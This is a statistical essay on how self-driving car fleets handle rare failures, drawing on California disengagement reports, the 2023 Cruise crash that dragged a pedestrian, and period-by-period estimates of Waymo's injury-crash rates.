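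Waymo's record suggests that companies can partly overcome the curse of rarity. Liu and Feng themselves propose training only on rare events, and Waymo's Critic already picks out poor driving for retraining. Liu and Feng also called it impractical to drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to evaluate a system's safety, but Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a comparable distance.

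Cummings argued in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that AI lacks the contextual reasoning needed when uncertainty grows quickly and a system must adapt to unknowns. Her slides for *Deploying AI*, on lessons from self-driving cars, state as a rule that probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgement under uncertainty. Human drivers also meet unfamiliar situations, but they usually cope by slowing down and working out what is going on. If a driverless car can't do this, nearly every new kind of situation is a potential failure. If it succeeds 99 times out of 100, its failure rate is a hundredth of the rate at which it meets new situations, whatever the value of s.

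Liu and Feng are more hopeful than Cummings about this. They note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they think models trained on broad data may eventually generalise similarly, although such models still produce false information.

### Adding a new kind of road

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 faults that can show up on its old roads and has driven 100 million miles there. The company then starts driving on a new type of road, which accounts for 5% of all further miles. The fleet has another 200 faults that only this road type can trigger, and we assume for simplicity that the old faults don't show up there. If we use the worst-case limit N/(eT) as the actual failure rate, the failures per million miles are as follows.

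| Further miles | Old roads | New road type | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | no miles yet | 3.7 |
| 20 million | 3.1 | 73.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 million | 1.9 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| 400 million | 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The fleet's overall rate rises at first, then falls below its starting point after about 54 million further miles. By 100 million it is nearly a third lower than before the expansion. The company could then truthfully report its lowest overall rate yet, even though a mile on the new road type would still be nearly eight times as risky as a mile on the old roads. The rate on the new roads takes 400 million further miles to fall to the level where the old roads started, because only 20 million of those miles are on the new roads.

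These are upper limits, so the real rates would probably be lower, especially in the first few million miles. A company can also use safety drivers to find faults before it carries passengers. If it first drove five million test miles on the new roads, the limit there would start at 14.7 rather than at the much higher figures of the first weeks. But an average dominated by old roads is poor evidence about new ones, even if every fix works perfectly.

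Repeated expansion doesn't necessarily stop the overall rate from falling. The limit on that rate stays flat only if the total number of faults grows as fast as the total miles, which means each doubling of the miles must bring as many new faults as all the earlier driving did. Adding snow, freeways and a foreign country's traffic rules in quick succession might do that, but opening one more similar city is unlikely to.

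### How much a new city shares with the old ones

Waymo's main reply is that the fundamentals of driving are largely the same everywhere (Waymo, 2022). It argued that a driver should be ready for construction zones whether in a truck in Texas or a taxi in San Francisco. It had tested in 13 states so that its software would generalise and its engineers could concentrate on what was new about a place, such as the climate or particular road rules. In November 2025 it claimed that this was working. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, described the local peculiarities that need extra work as "becoming fewer with every city".

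Waymo gave no count of these peculiarities. The five cities are all in Texas or Florida, so they are an easy test of whether the software generalises. The basic claim must still be largely right, since most driving in Dallas is much like driving in Phoenix. But even if most situations in a new city are familiar, the number of surprises could rise sharply.

If a fleet with s = 2 has met a million unusual situations, 0.069% of its next ones will be new. Suppose it then enters a city where 99% of unusual situations come from the familiar mix and 1% are purely local. Nearly all of the local ones are new at first, so the share of unusual situations that are new rises to about 1.07%, more than 15 times as high. If 99.99% come from the familiar mix, the share rises by only about a seventh. A mature fleet meets so few new situations in the familiar mix that even a small share of local ones can outnumber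 them.

Waymo accepts that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and relies on simulation to find some of the rarest before its cars meet them. Koopman objected in his 2018 slides that simulation tests only what its makers have thought of. That objection is weaker against a model that generates scenes nobody specified. In 2026 Koopman conceded that generated data would probably help, but he bet that it wouldn't be enough.

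If the steady-fall view is right, a fleet entering its next city should have a smaller and shorter jump in failures than in the previous city, and most of those failures should be variants of known ones. Koopman's view implies that the jump will be about as large as before over the same distance, and that many of the new failures will come from local customs, roads or weather that the fleet had no chance to learn in earlier cities. It also implies that failures will cluster when a storm or public event affects many cars at once.

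Washington, D.C., would be a good test because it has motorcades, protests, security cordons and constant road closures. Cummings calls this sort of novelty the kryptonite of AI, according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026). She predicts traffic jams "unlike anything we've ever seen" if Waymo starts driverless service there. Traffic jams would hardly show up in crash statistics, so a low crash rate wouldn't prove her wrong.

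Waymo agrees that the district is unusual and says it has driven more than 300,000 miles there with a trained person behind the wheel. The city requires someone in that seat, and driverless service can't begin before 2027. In 300,000 miles the cars have probably met plenty of motorcades, but a situation that comes up once in a million miles would have had only about a one in four chance of appearing.

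## Disengagement reports and the Cruise crash of 2023

If rare failures shrink steadily, test cars should drive farther between disengagements over time, apart from temporary setbacks. Cruise's cars did so every year until 2023, when the company reported no disengagements. In October of that year, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. By this measure, Waymo's cars improved until 2020, got much worse in 2021 and had still not recovered in 2025. Yet of the two companies, only Waymo now runs a commercial driverless service in California.

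### Waymo's and Cruise's averages

The usual summary of a company's report is its number of test miles per disengagement. The reporting year runs from December to November. The table covers tests with a safety driver.

| Year | Waymo miles | Waymo disengagements | Waymo miles per disengagement | Cruise miles | Cruise disengagements | Cruise miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | – | – | – |
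| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | 127,516 | 105 | 1,214 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | 447,621 | 86 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | 876,104 | 21 | about 41,700 |
| 2022 | – | about 170 | under 29,000 | 863,111 | 9 | 95,901 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | 583,624 | 0 | none reported |
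| 2024 | – | – | under 19,234 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | – | – | – |

IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Cruise's cars drove less than five miles in June 2015, with more than 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles. By September 2016 the rate was below three. Cruise averaged 1,214 miles per disengagement in 2017, according to The Robot Report, and ten times that in 2019. The Verge reported that 43 of the 68 disengagements in 2019 came in the first six months. The 2022 figure comes from a blog post by the chip designer EnSilica, *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*.

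Cruise improved much faster than its mileage alone would predict. Its cumulative test miles, counted from the start of 2017, grew about 30-fold between the end of 2017 and the end of 2022. Under the power law of reliability growth with b = 0.5, that would have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 5.5. The rate fell by a factor of 79. That is nearly two of Karpathy's nines in five years, close to the pace he remembered at Tesla.

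Cruise's software may have improved that fast, or the company may have narrowed what it counted. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) quotes Cruise's claim of zero "reportable" disengagements in the last three months of 2020. The word "reportable" suggests there were others that Cruise didn't think it had to report.

Waymo's average also climbed at first. Hawkins's *Google's self-driving cars just got way better at driving themselves* described a large drop in Waymo's disengagements in 2016, and Crowe counted six straight years of improvement up to 2020. In 2021 Waymo drove more than three and a half times as many test miles as in 2020 and disengaged 292 times. At the 2020 rate it would have disengaged fewer than 80 times, a gap too large to be bad luck.

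Waymo said its disengagements rose because it had added the electric Jaguar I-Pace to its fleet, according to Hawkins in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*. Analysts at the market-research firm IDTechEx speculated in *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022) that San Francisco's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians had proved very difficult for cars used to easier places. Brad Templeton, who writes about robot cars, concluded in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that nobody could measure how much harder San Francisco was than Silicon Valley, because Waymo had changed its car and its main test city at about the same time.

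Driving in San Francisco probably doesn't fully explain the drop in Waymo's average distance between disengagements. Waymo had already expanded its testing there in 2018, as The Robot Report noted, and its average doubled that year. Cruise did all its California testing in the city and kept improving, although the two companies may have counted disengagements differently. The Jaguar probably doesn't fully explain the drop either, because engineers should be able to remove most of a new car's early faults within a year or two, and in 2025 Waymo's average was still about a third below its 2020 peak. By then much of Waymo's routine driving had moved into commercial service, so its safety drivers were probably testing mostly new software, new cars and new places.

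Waymo's average more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, but even after many millions of miles it had only partly recovered from the setback. This is weak evidence against the view that failure rates fall steadily, because the mix of test driving kept changing.

### Filling in 2022 and checking a smoother curve

Waymo's 2022 figure in the table is an inference. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) compiles 39,273 disengagements from all companies' reports for 2019 to 2022, but it seems to count most of the reports from the first three years twice. It lists 241 for Cruise, which is exactly what you get by doubling Cruise's counts for 2019, 2020 and 2021 and adding the nine for 2022. Its total for 2020, 6,934, is also nearly twice the sum of the companies' own figures in Crowe's article, about 3,700.

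The reports list 1,016 disengagements for Waymo, and the same correction leaves 170 for 2022. All companies together drove about 5.8 million test miles that year, including about a million by Cruise and Apple. Even if Waymo drove all the rest, it averaged fewer than 29,000 miles per disengagement, and probably far fewer. Its 2024 average is known only to be below 19,234 miles, because the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reports that figure for 2025 as an improvement on the year before.

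*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows a much smoother curve, with Waymo's average rising from 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020 to 36,908, then 48,712, then 59,996 in 2023. The paper cites the DMV's reports as its source, but its table lists 63 Waymo disengagements for 2021, when the company reported 292 (it reported 63 in 2017), and 119 for 2023, when it reported 212. The table also gives Cruise 54 disengagements in 2023, when it reported none. For these two companies, only the 2020 rows match the figures that journalists took from the DMV. The paper's conclusion that leading companies improve by about 19% to 25% a year is therefore poorly supported.

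The statistical studies described earlier used data from before Waymo's fall. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data, and the 2021 study of recurrent events modelled each company's disengagements between 2017 and 2019 as repeated events whose rate depends on the miles driven. Waymo's average miles per disengagement fell by almost three-quarters in 2021, even though it had improved throughout the years studied and extending that trend would have predicted another gain. Zhao and colleagues had warned about this kind of break in a trend.

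### Nuro and Zoox

Nuro, which is building a robotaxi service with Uber, averaged 5,034 miles per disengagement in 2020, 2,044 in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The last two figures appear in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Consumer Watchdog wanted to show that Nuro wasn't ready, because it was campaigning against an Uber ballot measure that it said would limit the company's liability for crashes. Still, its figures show a real change. Nuro disengaged 244 times in 157,561 miles in 2025, compared with about 77 times if it had kept its 2024 rate. But Nuro was preparing for a launch in San Francisco, so it may have been testing a different car on harder streets, as Waymo did in 2021.

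Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, reported four disengagements in 710,409 miles in 2023 and 20 in 1,213,646 miles in 2025. Its average distance between disengagements fell from 177,602 miles to 60,682. If the cars had been equally good in both years, a fall at least this large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The cars therefore probably got worse, but four disengagements in 2023 are too few to tell by how much.

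Small disengagement counts make rankings of companies close to meaningless. In 2021 the Chinese developer AutoX had the most miles per disengagement in California, with one disengagement in 50,100 miles. IDTechEx pointed out that a second disengagement would have halved its score.

### Why the average misleads

The biggest problem is that each company decides what to report. The Verge noted that companies had a lot of leeway in applying the state's definition of a disengagement. Safety drivers often take over when the car would have coped without them. Templeton explains that sophisticated teams rebuild the event in a simulator to check whether it would have. Some companies may then leave the event out of the report, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Templeton guessed that companies averaging more than about 2,000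 miles per disengagement were filtering this way and that many of the others weren't.

Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles in 2017, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2018). It reported none in 2023. It is hard to believe that its cars improved that much. Sources also disagree about the causes of individual disengagements. EnSilica says eight of Cruise's nine disengagements in 2022 were to prevent accidents caused by other drivers. In *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* (Edge AI and Vision Alliance), IDTechEx analyst James Jeffs attributes only four to bad driving by people nearby.

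A second distortion comes from the safety drivers, who initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023. The driving system initiated the other 21. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will therefore have a worse average than one that tells them to wait, though its testing is safer. Chris Urmson, who used to run Google's self-driving project, told Claims Journal that measuring companies this way could make drivers feel pressured not to intervene. That would be dangerous because the driver is the last protection against a crash.

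A company's disengagement rate also depends on where it drives. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, said in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* that to improve his score he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do the real testing elsewhere. Companies could do that because other states, such as Arizona and Florida, didn't require them to disclose disengagements. Cruise, by contrast, said it tested in San Francisco because the crowded streets helped its cars improve faster. That makes its rising average more impressive than the same rise on suburban roads.

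Because the reports omit commercial service, a company's average miles per disengagement can also fall when it stops testing on the streets where its cars do best, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 50,000 miles on familiar streets and once every 5,000 miles on unfamiliar ones, and it splits its test miles equally between them. Its average is about 9,100 miles. If it then opens a commercial service on the familiar streets and tests only on the unfamiliar ones, its average drops to 5,000 miles, even though the company has made progress. A similar shift may explain part of Waymo's slow recovery.

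For the question of whether new kinds of failure keep appearing, the reports have a further weakness, which is that their descriptions are too vague. Waymo sorted its 63 disengagements in 2017 as follows:

- 19 unwanted manoeuvres by the car
- 16 perception discrepancies
- 13 hardware discrepancies
- 9 software discrepancies
- 5 wrong predictions of what other road users would do
- 1 recklessly behaving road user

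A "perception discrepancy" might be a fault that engineers had repeatedly tried to fix or one that nobody had seen before. In the data that Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban collected, the largest class of causes is "operator takeover" (39%), which describes what the driver did rather than what went wrong.

Companies' attitudes to disengagement figures have varied. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. A year later Cruise advertised a tenfold improvement in its rate. Waymo celebrated halving its rate in 2018, but criticised the measure in early 2020 and again in early 2021. The second criticism is hard to dismiss as an excuse, because Waymo then had the best average in the state. Waymo said that its tests covered different vehicles, software and environments, so the rate in any one year could not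 predict real-world performance. Its own average worsened a year later, which supports this argument.

Average miles per disengagement can reveal large differences. A company whose cars need a human to take over every mile isn't ready to remove the human, and an improvement from 1,214 miles to tens of thousands in the same city is probably real progress. But the averages can't separate good companies from slightly better ones, or show how a car will behave in a situation it has rarely encountered.

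### What California collects instead

The California DMV came to a similar conclusion, dropping disengagement reporting in April 2026 because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Commenters on the draft rules had argued that the old requirement produced a burdensome number of reports of routine events unrelated to safety.

The main replacement is called a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving. During tests with a safety driver, a company has to report such a failure only if the driver takes over because of it, so precautionary takeovers no longer count.

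The California DMV also proposed, in February 2026, to collect:

- every case in which a driverless car becomes immobilised
- traffic violations for which police issue a notice
- crashes, on the same terms as the federal order of June 2025
- miles driven, in commercial service as well as in testing
- hard braking during tests, on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph

Hard braking here means decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second and slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The final rules kept the broad categories of system failures, immobilisations, hard braking, crashes and mileage, according to the California DMV, and let police issue notices for moving violations.

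Mileage in commercial service is the most useful addition, since it should let outsiders calculate failure rates for the cars that carry the public. Hard braking is a better measure than a takeover in one respect, because a sensor records it and nobody has to decide whether it was necessary. But under the proposal, companies would report hard braking only for tests, not for commercial service, and would leave out tests on slower city streets, where cars meet most of their pedestrians.

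The change also has drawbacks. The old series ends in November 2025 and won't be comparable with the new one. The California Code of Regulations had required companies to describe the circumstances of disengagements, including the type of road. These descriptions were vague, but they gave outsiders some idea of what had gone wrong. The new categories will also work poorly when a car's software makes a mistake with high confidence. The sensors and computers may all be working, so a company could reasonably report no malfunction, and the car may neither stop nor brake hard.

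### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise reported its first 6,365 miles of testing without anyone aboard in its 2021 report, with no disengagements. Its 2023 report listed 2,064,728 driverless miles, more than Waymo's 1,188,928, and for most of that year Cruise also ran a commercial robotaxi service in San Francisco. In 2023 it published a comparison in which its driverless cars had fewer than half as many collisions per mile as human drivers in similar conditions. By then Cruise had favourable averages both from testing with safety drivers and from driving without them.

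Cruise's cars also had some odd failures. Jeffs describes one that drove through the caution tape around a closed junction on 21 March 2023 and hit a fallen telegraph pole. A human driver would almost certainly have understood the tape.

On 2 October a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which did not stop in time and hit her too. The Cruise car should then have stayed still, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet and stopped with a wheel on her leg. She was seriously injured.

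Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor crashes, since a car that stops in a live lane can cause another one. The software followed that rule as its designers intended, but it had misclassified the collision. The danger came from the error and the rule together, the sort of unusual combination of ordinary things that worries Koopman.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled its 950 cars to update the software that controls how they respond to a collision, so that a car would stay stopped after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending years and billions of dollars on it.

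### What a good average could have foretold

Cruise reported no disengagements in 583,624 miles for 2023, the year of the crash. This is a good result but only limited evidence of how rare disengagements had become, because cars that needed a human once every 195,000 miles on average would have had a 5% chance of getting through the year without one. If the cars had kept needing a human every 95,901 miles, as in 2022, the chance would have been about one in 440. So either the cars had improved again or Cruise had changed what it reported. The Robot Report commented at the time that it was unclear why Cruise had reported none.

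Disengagement reports have little bearing on the crash of 2 October, because a safety driver would have hidden the fault. If a car with a safety driver had hit a pedestrian in the same way, the driver would have braked and held the car still, and the car would never have carried out its plan to pull over. Cruise might have found the mistake by replaying the event in a simulator, but only if somebody thought to check what the car would have done after the impact. Test driving with a safety driver is therefore especially poor evidence of how a car behaves after a crash.

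Testing without a safety driver could have exposed the fault, but not through disengagements. As Templeton points out, a car with nobody aboard can disengage only if remote staff order it to stop or its software reports a failure. When the Cruise car began to pull over, its software had detected no error in its response to the crash, so it had no failure to report. The same was true of the car that drove through the caution tape.

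The situation was also rare. If another vehicle throws a pedestrian into a test car's path once in five million miles, the cars with safety drivers had about an 11% chance of encountering this in 2023. Five million is a guess for illustration, and the true figure may be much larger. Cruise had reported around 6.5 million test miles in California since 2017, including those without safety drivers, so by Bishop and Bloomfield's formula its most dangerous remaining faults should have been about this rare. The steady-fall view allows for a few very rare faults after so little driving, so the crash alone is not evidence against it. But the crash is evidence that a falling average doesn't mean those faults are mild.

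Crash rates have a similar limitation when crashes are few. Jeffs counted 288 collisions involving Californian test cars in autonomous mode between 2019 and 2023, and he attributed 22 of them to the driving system. He found one major injury in nearly four million miles of testing without a driver, and compared this with about one injury every 1.25 million miles on all American roads. But the national figure includes minor injuries, so the comparison favours the driverless cars. One major injury in that distance is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 700,000 miles to one per 150 million miles. Cruise's comparison may well have been right about ordinary collisions, which were common enough to count, but it provided almost no evidence about injuries as severe as the one in October, because none had occurred when Cruise published it.

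A regulator who looked beyond the average could have asked more useful questions, such as how the car decides that it has hit somebody and what it does if it can't tell where the person is. A safety case, which California now requires, could answer them. The March incident with the caution tape was also a warning, because it showed that Cruise's software could keep driving when it had misunderstood the scene. The disengagement count did not reflect this, and Cruise's crash comparison would have counted the fallen pole as one minor collision among many.

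Jeffs expected Cruise's fleet to do much better in a repeat of the crash once the company had updated the software, and he was probably right. But General Motors closed the robotaxi business before Cruise's cars returned to driverless service, so nobody found out how many other kinds of collision the software would have misclassified.

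## Waymo's crash rate as its fleet has grown

Cruise published its crash comparison after too few miles to cover severe crashes, but Waymo has driven much farther. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, more than half of them since September 2025, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo's first such comparison, which covered only 7.1 million miles, found a reduction of about 85%, so its crash rate relative to human drivers doesn't seem to have improved with 38 times as much driving.

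Waymo's driving may have stopped improving, the company may have moved into harder places, or changes in how the rate is calculated may be hiding progress. The published figures alone are not enough to tell, because each release averages over every driverless mile since 2020. Subtracting each release's crash and mile totals from the next release's gives a rate for the period between them.

### The successive releases

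Full cells in the table give Waymo's crashes per million miles, then the human benchmark, then the percentage reduction.

| Data up to | Million miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.1 | – | – | 0.42 / 2.78 / 85% |
| January 2025 | 56.7 | 85% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 96.0 | 91% | 0.35 / 1.66 / 79% | 80% |
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 0.02 / 0.23 / 90% | 0.31 / 1.66 / 82% | 0.74 / 3.97 / 81% |
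| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.02 / 0.22 / 92% | 0.28 / 1.63 / 83% | 0.71 / 3.90 / 82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 0.01 / 0.23 / 94% | 0.30 / 1.68 / 82% | 0.71 / 3.91 / 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 / 95% | 0.29 / 1.61 / 82% | 0.67 / 3.77 / 82% |

The 56.7 million miles come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues wrote for Waymo, and the 85% comes from Harvey (2025), *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. For June 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI gives 34 airbag crashes, compared with 159 expected from human drivers, and EVMagz gives the reduction in serious injuries. Waymo also uses 34 airbag crashes in a worked example, but over 71.1 million miles. The June count and Waymo's example can both be right only if its cars went the next 25 million miles without an airbag crash, when seven or eight would have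 been normal. The larger mileage fits the published 79%.

The 85% reduction in injury crashes is based on three crashes, all with minor injuries. Three crashes could plausibly occur with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the real reduction could have been anywhere from 56% to 97%. The change from 85% to 82% is therefore no evidence that the cars got worse.

Waymo also changed its calculation in October 2024, according to its release notes (Waymo 2025). It began counting crashes in which somebody reported an injury of unknown severity, which added a handful to its own total. It also adjusted the human benchmark for location, weighting each small area by how much Waymo drives there, because taxi trips cluster in dense districts where human drivers crash more often. This raised the human injury rate by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. If the same factor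 still applies, the June 2026 benchmark would be about 2.92 under the old method, and the reduction would be 77% instead of 82%. The adjustment seems fair, but the earliest and latest percentages aren't comparable because of it.

The reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown from 90% to 95% since September 2025, but this is based on very few crashes. The published rates imply three by September 2025, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, and still three by June 2026. If the rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a 10% chance of all three falling in the first 127 million miles. The count since September 2025 may also rise from zero, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only when a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

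### The rate in each period

Splitting Waymo's mileage into shorter periods weakens the statistics, as the company argues, but the total is now large enough to estimate a rough trend.

Multiplying the rounded crash rates on Waymo's safety page by the miles driven gives the number of crashes. Up to September 2025, Waymo reported 0.90 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles over 25.47 million miles, which works out to 22.9, or 23 crashes. The same calculation gives 33 in Phoenix, 34 in San Francisco and 4 in Austin. The total of 94 crashes over 127.2 million miles is 0.74 per million, which matches the published rate. Waymo's December figures give 122 crashes in 170.7 million miles, so the last three months of 2025 had 28 crashes in 43.6 million miles, or 0.64 per million.

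These counts vary by chance, and a Poisson interval allows for that. The Poisson distribution describes how often independent events happen in a fixed amount of exposure, here miles driven. For 28 crashes, the 95% interval runs from 18.6 to 40.5. There would be only a 2.5% chance of 28 or more crashes if the true average were 18.6, and the same chance of 28 or fewer if it were 40.5. Dividing by 43.6 million miles gives a range of 0.43 to 0.93 crashes per million miles.

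The next table does this for each period. It leaves out Atlanta because all of its mileage entered the total at once in March 2026.

| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Airbag crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 (0.60–0.90) | 39 | 0.31 (0.22–0.42) |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 (0.43–0.93) | 9 | 0.21 (0.09–0.39) |
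| January–March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 | 0.65 (0.44–0.94) | 17 | 0.38 (0.22–0.61) |
| April–June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 | 0.53 (0.34–0.78) | 13 | 0.27 (0.15–0.47) |

Waymo occasionally reclassifies an old crash, and subtraction would then put the change in the wrong quarter. The counts are small enough that one or two such cases would matter for a single quarter, but they would not change the overall pattern.

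After September 2025 the four cities had 82 injury crashes in 135.5 million miles, or 0.60 per million, which is 18% below the earlier rate. If the true rate had not changed, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. There were 39 airbag crashes before October 2025 and 39 after, though the cars drove 7% more miles in the later period.

Waymo's crash rate would have fallen slightly more if its mix of cities had stayed the same. Los Angeles, where its cars have the most injury crashes per mile, went from 20% of the miles in the earlier period to 31% in the later one. With the earlier mix, the later rate would have been about 0.58, 22% below the earlier rate.

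San Francisco had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Waymo's injury rate there was 0.88 per million miles up to September 2025 and 0.48 afterwards. But over the same months Waymo spread from the city into the rest of the Bay Area, where driving is easier, and its human benchmark for the area dropped from 7.91 to 6.71. If Waymo calculated the benchmark the same way each time, the human rate on the newer miles would be only about 5.6, which is 29% lower than the earlier benchmark.

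In the same comparison across all four cities, Waymo's cars had 18% fewer injury crashes per mile over the next 135.5 million miles than over the first 127.2 million, but most of that fall seems to come from easier roads. Human drivers would have had about 505 injury crashes on the first set of miles and about 463 on the second. Waymo's cars had 18.6% as many as human drivers on the first set and 17.7% as many on the second.

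The exponent b in the power law of reliability growth gives another way to measure this. Going from 94 crashes at 127.2 million miles to 176 at 262.7 million gives

b = ln(176/94) / ln(262.7/127.2) ≈ 0.86

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. That range includes 1 (no improvement) and lies mostly above NIST's typical industrial values, so Waymo's injury crashes are falling more slowly than the faults in most equipment under development. With b = 0.5, there would have been about 41 new injury crashes in the later period instead of 82.

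### The crashes that remain

A slow decline is consistent with the steady-fall view, because many crashes don't depend on Waymo's software. Of the 183 injury crashes up to June 2026, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Human drivers would have had about 169 such collisions, so Waymo's reduction is only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections.

Waymo's cars are probably the ones hit from behind in most of these crashes. In data up to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 15 rear-end crashes between a driverless Waymo car and one other vehicle that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The Waymo car was hit from behind in 13 of them. Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. They hit the vehicle in front at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did.

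Teoh and colleagues also judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five of 64 such crashes of all types, and possibly in another five. That is about 0.1 to 0.2 crashes per million miles. If better software halved that rate, the total crash rate would fall by only about 8%, too little to detect in a year's figures.

The total crash rate is therefore a poor measure of whether Waymo's own failures are becoming rarer. The number of crashes Waymo's cars caused each year would be a better one, but nobody publishes it. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes over several months and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. This suggests that software errors cause few serious crashes, but it doesn't show a trend.

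Crash types provide a rough substitute. A car that hits a kerb or a pole with no other vehicle involved is usually at fault. Including Atlanta, Waymo's cars had two single-vehicle injury crashes in the first 127 million miles and none in the next 144 million, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 38. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 12% per mile and other injury crashes by 21%. The steady-fall view predicts this pattern, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

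The rate per mile of secondary crashes with injuries, which follow from another collision, rose by about two-thirds, however. Waymo's cars had eight up to September 2025 and 15 since. Waymo still has 59% fewer of them than human drivers would. With so few events, a rise in one of ten or so crash types isn't surprising.

### Whether new cities start out worse

Both views of rare failures predict more trouble when a fleet enters new conditions. Austin and Atlanta are the newest cities in Waymo's published comparison. These are the results for injury crashes up to June 2026:

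| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rates vary much less between cities than human rates do. Its Austin cars had four injury crashes in their first 6.3 million miles, or 0.63 per million, when the whole fleet's rate was 0.74. They then had three in 4.4 million miles, four in 5.1 million and none in 5.3 million. Its Atlanta cars had five in their first 5.4 million miles, or 0.93 per million, and two in the next 3.2 million.

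Waymo (2026) cites Atlanta as a clear illustration of how well its driving carries over to a city with different roads and traffic. In its first published results there, the cars had 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, both statistically significant. Waymo also reports no serious-injury crashes, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers, but this is weak evidence because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, says in Waymo's post that the consistency across locations "helps support the strength of the conclusions".

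I accept that Waymo's cars don't become nearly as dangerous as human drivers when they enter a new city, but a smaller rise in their crash rate could easily go unnoticed.

Waymo had five injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. On average, it would have had about four at the fleet's rate and about five if Atlanta's true rate had been 50% higher. Waymo would need to drive roughly 24 million miles in a city just to have an even chance of detecting a 50% jump in injury crashes, and by then the city would no longer be new.

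Teoh and colleagues calculated the rate of driverless Waymo crashes that people might have reported to the police, per million miles, by city and year. From 2023 to 2024, the rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix, from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco, and from 1.75 to 1.18 over all locations. Austin's rate in 2024 was 3.6, slightly worse than the human rate of 3.48, but that came from two crashes in little more than half a million miles. The overall fall could also be luck, since it rests on only 16 crashes in 2023, but it is what one would expect if new cities begin with more faults and engineers then fix them.

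### Checks from outside Waymo

Teoh and colleagues' study is the most useful check on Waymo's figures because the researchers judged for themselves which crashes people would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

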